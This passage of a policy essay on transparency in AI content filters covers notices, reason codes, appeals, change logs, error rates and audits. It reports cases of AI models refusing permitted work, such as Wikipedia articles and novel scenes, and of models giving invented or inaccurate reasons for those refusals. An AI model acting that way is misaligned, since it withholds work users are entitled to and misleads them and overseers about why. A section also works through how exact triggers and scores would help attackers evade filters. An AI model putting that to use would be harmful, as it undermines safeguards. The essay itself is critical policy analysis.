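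An invented explanation for a blocked text can cause more self-censorship than no explanation. For example, if a writer's chapter describes a murder in a virus laboratory, the classifier may block it because of the virology while the chatbot's explanation cites the violence. She cuts the murder, but the classifier blocks the new version too. She now has a false idea of the rules and has lost a scene that they didn't prohibit.

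A record of the decision avoids this problem. When a classifier flags text, the system can log the category and the action taken, then show the user that entry. The code Anthropic gives developers is a notice of this kind. It correctly identifies which filter acted, even if the classifier misjudged the text.

Records can be too vague to be useful. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles and found that GPT-5 sometimes returned an error message stating only that OpenAI had limited access "for safety reasons". At other times, it wrote a specific explanation in ordinary prose. The error message is more trustworthy because the model did not write it, though users would naturally prefer the explanation.

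The same problem can arise when the model itself refuses, without any separate filter. A model that declines a request and adds a reason is generating both as text, and the reason need not describe what caused the refusal. Dai and colleagues found several reasons that were hard to believe:

- GPT models cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licences allow anyone to copy its articles with attribution.
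- GPT-5 refused the article "Tech bro" because it could not verify recent claims about real people, but repeated many other pages about public figures or recent events.
- GPT-4.1 refused some articles as too long, then gave the same reason again after the researchers had cut them to 19,000 characters, about the median length in the collection.

Shortening the articles is a simple way to test whether length, the stated reason for the refusals, was the real one. If it was, the shortened articles should get through, but only some did. For the rest, length was probably not the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 had repeated many longer articles.

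The successes are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 refused 173 of the articles on some dates and repeated them on others, so a few of the shortened texts might have got through by chance. Cutting an article can also remove the passage that caused the refusal. A stricter test would resend the original text as well. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 articles are refused for length, and that 20 get through when resent unchanged and 30 when shortened. Shortening would then account for only about ten of the successes. Cutting different parts of the text would then show whether length or content caused the refusals.

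The Oversight Board's test of protest flyers found a similar mismatch between Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated reason and its behaviour. Both that test and the Wikipedia one concern refusals by the models themselves, so neither checked how accurately a chatbot explains a block by a separate classifier. A company could check this more easily than outsiders because it has the classifier's records. It could ask the chatbot to explain a sample of blocked requests and count how often the answer matches the recorded rule.

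## Proposals for informing users about rules and decisions

A company that shows users an entry from a filter's log still has to decide what the entry should contain. Free-expression groups worked out much of the answer before ChatGPT existed, because social networks had the same problem.

The best-known proposals are the Santa Clara Principles, which a group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics first published in 2018. Twelve large companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, have since endorsed the Principles. Fourteen organisations wrote the longer second version in 2020 and 2021. It is voluntary, and the organisations did not intend it as a template for regulation.

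The Principles cover actions a company takes against users' posts and accounts for breaking its rules. A chatbot provider would have to extend them to text that a user asked for but never received, and to model switches unrelated to rule violations, such as ChatGPT's rerouting of emotional messages.

### One page of rules, with examples

Under the Principles, companies should publish their rules in one central place, with examples of what they allow and prohibit. The page should also explain what the company demotes and when it suspends accounts. Gao and colleagues recommend a similar page for AI tools, separate from the rules of any social network attached to the tool. One Midjourney user in their study had read advice to avoid nudity and "fixation on the naked breast", and asked whether a male torso was allowed, which Midjourney could have answered with a pair of example pictures.

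OpenAI's Model Spec comes closest to such a page. It separates hard rules, which nobody can override, from defaults, which users can change. It also pairs good answers with bad ones. If someone asks for help with a tobacco company's business plan, the good answer provides the plan and the bad one begins with ethical questions. OpenAI argues that publishing the intended behaviour helps people tell whether what a model does is "a bug or a feature". If the model refuses a novelist's bayonet scene, she can check the Spec's exception for artistic work and conclude that the refusal was a bug.

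She can't do that for a classifier, because the Spec does not describe the filters around the model. A page covering the model, the classifiers and the account penalties together would fill this gap, but OpenAI would also need to promise to keep it complete. A commenter on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, pointed out that OpenAI could otherwise start keeping its real rules secret the next year without breaking any commitment.

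Writing the page takes little work, and other companies can start from OpenAI's text, which is in the public domain, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The main risk is that people will falsely claim to be writing a novel to qualify for an exception. This is a serious problem when they request laboratory instructions, which work equally well outside a novel, but it matters much less when they request gore.

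### Notices and reason codes

Under the Principles, a company should send the user a notice explaining which content broke which specific rule, how the company detected the breach and how to appeal. The user should be able to read the notice even after losing the account. Companies may make exceptions for things like spam and malware, but should publish those exceptions. EU law already requires much of this from hosting platforms.

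AI tools often give users far less information. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an article about Lavender, an AI system that Israel's military used in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused, citing "blocked content", while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all provided summaries. El Touny could think of three explanations that fitted the notice: a policy about the conflict, a rule on dangerous information, or a filter for graphic material. El Touny suggests that Copilot could have given a specific reason, warned about graphic content or asked for the user's age.

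Gao and colleagues would also tell users whether the filter blocked the prompt or the output. If the filter blocked the prompt, the writer has a reason to reword it. If it blocked the output, the same prompt might work on a second try, because the model will write something different.

A machine-readable reason code lets software pass such details on automatically. Anthropic's classifiers send developers one of five codes. Four cover cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's internal reasoning. The fifth, "general_harms", covers every other part of the usage policy. A blocked bayonet scene would probably get that code, so the novelist would not learn whether the problem was violence, sex or something else. Some refusals have no code, and Anthropic describes this as permanent.

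The codes seem to be fairly recent, since an earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* stated that a refusal came with no further message. According to the current version, only refusals by classifiers carry a code. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Asking the model to add a code would not help much, because it could invent the code as easily as it invents a reason.

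Developers also have to display the information. If an application uses Anthropic's automatic fallback, a marker shows where one model took over from another. For about an hour afterwards, though, requests in the conversation can go straight to the replacement model without a new marker. If an application shows only the markers, users won't know which model wrote those replies. The application should show the name of the answering model, which every response includes.

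### Four levels of disclosure

Companies often object that disclosure helps people evade filters. How strong this objection is depends on what they disclose.

| Level | Example | What a writer gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | "We ban extreme gore, except in fiction" | She can plan a scene and recognise a mistake | A way to disguise a request |
| Occurrence | "A filter stopped this reply" | She can stop rewording and try another tool | Confirmation that an attempt failed |
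| Category | "Graphic violence" | She knows which rule to look up | Very little |
| Exact trigger | "'Twisted the blade' scored 0.83; the limit is 0.80" | She can change one phrase | Directions for getting past the filter |

Telling users the category of a blocked request helps honest users much more than attackers. Someone who asks how to make a virus more contagious already knows that the subject is biology, but a novelist whose murder scene takes place in a laboratory may not realize that biology was the reason for the block. If a request touched on two restricted subjects, an attacker might learn which one caused the block, but could also find that out by asking about each separately.

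Telling users that a filter acted gives attackers more information, because they learn which attempts failed. Anthropic used this argument to defend its hidden restriction on AI development. But users can already see an outright refusal, so the argument applies mainly to silent switches and weakened answers.

Revealing exact triggers can help attackers get around the filter, especially if scores are included. Suppose an attacker has 20 possible edits to a blocked request, that four of them together would get it through, and that making more than four would ruin it. If the attacker sees only whether each attempt passed, finding the right four among 4,845 possible combinations takes about 2,400 attempts on average. If every attempt also returns a score, and each useful edit lowers it a little, the attacker can identify all four in 20 attempts by testing each edit separately. This leaves the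 company much less time to notice the attack.

Not telling users what triggered a block makes it harder for honest users to fix their requests. One ChatGPT user complained about rewriting a message ten times to find the offending words. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend that companies whose tools block particular words publish the full list. This is reasonable for gore or nudity, because a user who evades the filter with a synonym only gets a gory or nude image. Publishing the terms that trigger a bioweapons filter would be a much worse idea. A company can decide how much detail to publish for each subject.

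### A specimen notice

In this invented example, a classifier wrongly stops a chatbot halfway through a bayonet fight for a war novel. The writer sees this notice:

> An automatic check stopped this reply before the end for graphic violence. Rule 4 bans extreme gore but allows it in fiction. This block does not count toward a warning or a ban, and we saved your prompt and chapter notes. If you are writing fiction, you can choose "Continue as fiction", and we will mark any passage we soften. If we made a mistake, you can request a second check with reference GV-2071, and we will answer within an hour.

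| Line | What it lets her do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Stop blaming her prompt or the model | The score and the threshold |
| Subject and rule | Look up the rule and cite the exception | The phrase that triggered the filter |
| No warning or ban | Write the next battle without fearing for her account | How many flags, and of what kind, lead to a review |
| Saved work | Continue elsewhere without retyping | Nothing that matters for security |
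| Continue as fiction | Get the scene and see what the tool changed | Where the limits for fiction lie |
| Second check | Contest the block and refer to it later | How the second check works |

The third line probably does the most to reduce the chilling effect, because it addresses the fear of losing an account. The line must be true, though, so a company that counts blocks toward a ban should say that instead.

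The notice also describes what the system did without accusing her of anything, so it is accurate even if the filter was wrong. The second line comes directly from the classifier's record.

For a thriller about a laboratory-made virus, the company should drop the fifth line, since anyone could claim to be writing fiction to get working instructions. It could keep most of the others but might have to weaken the promise about bans, because repeated requests about dangerous viruses can be a warning sign.

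### Appeals with a deadline

The Santa Clara Principles call for appeals to a person who was not involved in the original decision and who knows the language and cultural context. Users should be able to add information, follow the appeal's progress and receive a reasoned answer. A novelist, for example, could send the chapter surrounding a flagged scene. The Principles also say companies should consider a faster process for urgent material, such as political posts during an election. *Speech in the Machine*, a 2023 paper from the American writers' organisation PEN America, also calls for accessible and effective appeals wherever AI automates decisions.

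The sample notice promises a second check, but not one by a person, because people could not review every contested refusal. The filter in the invented example near the start flagged 10,940 out of a million requests. If users contested 5% of those flags and each review took five minutes, reviewers would need about 46 hours per million requests. A service with a billion requests a day would need about 5,700 people each reviewing for eight hours every day.

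A slower and more accurate model could do the second check, with people reviewing a random sample of its decisions. Platforms could then reserve human appeals for account suspensions and closures, which are far rarer and more damaging. The Principles also give priority to the most severe restrictions.

The proposals require companies to tell users how long an appeal will take but set no maximum. A company could meet that requirement by announcing a five-month wait, like the one a DALL-E user had. A deadline works better if missing it has a consequence. Automatically reopening the account would be risky, because banned attackers could file so many appeals that the company missed its deadlines. Automatically letting the user download her drafts after 14 days would be safer, and would protect much of what she fears losing.

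Human review also reduces users' privacy. A writer may not want a stranger to read an unfinished chapter, so the company should let her choose which text to submit.

### Change logs

With a change log, users could see when a filter became stricter or looser. When GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 began refusing Wikipedia articles on abortion in September 2025, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had changed a rule or made a mistake. A dated log entry would have made this clear. Fortune (2026) reported a similar problem at Anthropic, where developers complained that the company had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

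Anthropic has published the beginnings of a change log. Its help page for Fable 5 gives the date of a biology classifier update, August 6, 2026, and lists the products that would get the new version later. The page has no history of earlier changes, so a biologist cannot look up when a question stopped working.

Companies could run a fixed set of permitted requests through their filters after each adjustment, and add a log entry when the share blocked in any subject changes by more than, say, two percentage points. The entry should give the date, the subject, whether the share rose or fell, and whether the change was deliberate. Companies adjust their filters constantly, so logging every adjustment would make the important ones hard to find.

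Attackers would also read the log of filter changes. If they saw that a company had loosened its cybersecurity filter, they would know when to try again, so the company could reasonably delay publishing that entry for a few weeks. A delay is harder to justify for changes to a filter on violent fiction.

### Published error rates

Under the Principles, companies should report how accurate their automated systems are for each language and type of content, ideally every three months and in a machine-readable format. They should also report how many appeals succeeded and how many mistakes they corrected without an appeal.

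AI companies publish much less. Anthropic charges for some requests stopped by its filters with the lowest false-positive rates, but it does not publish those rates.

Measuring how often a filter blocks permitted requests is not very expensive. A company could take 1,000 permitted requests for violent fiction and count how many the filter blocks. If it blocked 50, the rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Checking that the requests were permitted would take about 33 hours, at two minutes each. The company could pay writers to supply the requests, so no one would have to read customers' drafts.

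Each error rate should cover a narrow subject, such as violent fiction rather than all fiction, because a low average can hide frequent mistakes in one area. Successful appeals can't replace these rates because many users never appeal.

False-positive rates are of little use to attackers because they measure how often harmless requests are blocked. The share of harmful requests that get through is more sensitive, but a company could show it to auditors without publishing it. Someone outside the company should see both numbers, because a company under pressure to report fewer false positives could let more harmful requests through.

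### Independent audits

The Principles encourage companies to open their systems to regular outside audits, and PEN America wants companies to publish the results. An auditor could check whether the published rules match the ones companies apply, whether the reason codes are accurate, and whether users see a notice each time.

OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec and has released the tests so others can repeat them. The tests use a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. That suits a general check, but a handful of prompts about violence can't measure how often the model refuses to help with war novels. The tests also don't cover the separate filters that cause many blocks.

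Reason codes make outside testing easier. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, records the code whenever one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request. Testers can therefore tell whether a classifier blocked a request or the model refused it, which many earlier audits could not do.

Relying on companies to volunteer information has not worked well so far. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the questions changed and companies were added, so the fall does not mean that each developer became more secretive, but an average of 40 is still low.

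Audits are among the more expensive proposals, and a company that picks both the auditor and the prompts can arrange a favorable result. Letting auditors read real conversations creates a privacy risk, but if they use only invented prompts, the results depend on who writes them. A reasonable compromise is to let auditors choose their own prompts and run them through the finished product with all its filters on.

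### Small providers and unread notices

A company with five employees cannot hold quarterly audits or staff an appeals department. The Santa Clara Principles therefore set general principles for every company but aim their detailed requirements at the largest or most mature ones.

Notices cost small companies much less than audits or detailed statistics do. Many small companies build on a larger company's model, so the larger company can supply the reason code and the name of the model that answered, and the small one only has to display them. A small company whose image generator blocks a list of words can publish that list in an afternoon. Cost is therefore a good reason to exempt small companies from audits and detailed statistics, but not to let them hide that a filter acted.

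People don't read long notices, which is a fair criticism of policy pages. A 5,000-word policy takes 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The specimen notice takes about 20 seconds and appears when the writer has a reason to read it, but even a short notice loses its effect if it appears 20 times a day. A company could show the full text the first time a subject comes up in a conversation, a small label after that, and the full text again if the subject changes.

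Long documents are still worth publishing for the few people who read them. One reader helped start the protest over Fable 5 by drawing attention to a passage in its system card.

### Changing the filter itself

Even a perfect notice would not give the novelist her scene. Reducing uncertainty is one of the reforms Penney wants, but he told Hendrix that reform has to begin with limits on the power of governments and large technology companies, including breaking up some of those companies. More competition could help writers if it gave them tools with different rules, but it would not help much if every competitor adopted the same cautious filter.

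Other proposals would change what the filter does. In Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*, the policy consultant Caroline De Cock argues that companies should restrict private chatbot conversations less than public posts. She compares these conversations to jotting down thoughts in a notebook. PEN America cites a similar view from a co-founder of Open Assistant, an independent chatbot, who suggested that social networks should police AI-generated text because it is likely to spread there.

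Readers of De Cock's article objected that private text becomes public as soon as someone posts a screenshot, and that a chatbot can't tell curiosity from bad faith. Both points are correct, but how much they matter depends on the type of harm. A gory scene does most of its harm, if any, when it reaches people who don't want to see it, and a social network can add a warning then. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous even if only one person reads them. A fake sexual picture of a real person falls in between, because it harms its target once it spreads, and the person who made it may have wanted that. The distinction between private and public use therefore supports looser rules for violent and offensive fiction, but offers little reason to loosen them for weapon instructions or fake sexual pictures.

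Companies can also offer partial help. Gao and colleagues recommend that when a filter is likely to be wrong, the tool should hide the content behind a warning or produce a modified version instead of blocking it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) includes a similar option. Models should follow instructions except in certain categories, where they should either refuse or give a "safe completion", which helps as far as is safe.

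A battle scene with one softened wound is more useful to the novelist than no scene. But if the tool doesn't tell her about the change, its partial help becomes another kind of undisclosed filtering, and she may publish a tamer book than she meant to write. The mark promised in the specimen notice prevents this with almost no downside.

Adult settings would let people choose for themselves without necessarily loosening every rule. According to TechYes, the adult mode that OpenAI was exploring in early 2025 would have allowed some erotica while keeping its bans on revenge porn and deepfakes. A checkbox for users to confirm they are over 18 costs almost nothing, but a child can tick it. Checking identity documents works better, but it leaves the company with a record linking a real name to a taste for violent or sexual fiction, which could deter some of the adults the setting is for.

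Gao and colleagues go further and suggest filters that users can adjust for each task. To limit abuse, they would offer the setting only to people with no history of malicious use, and add parental controls. The history requirement could easily exclude the writers who most need the setting, if wrongful flags count against them. The company should therefore count only violations that a human reviewer has confirmed.
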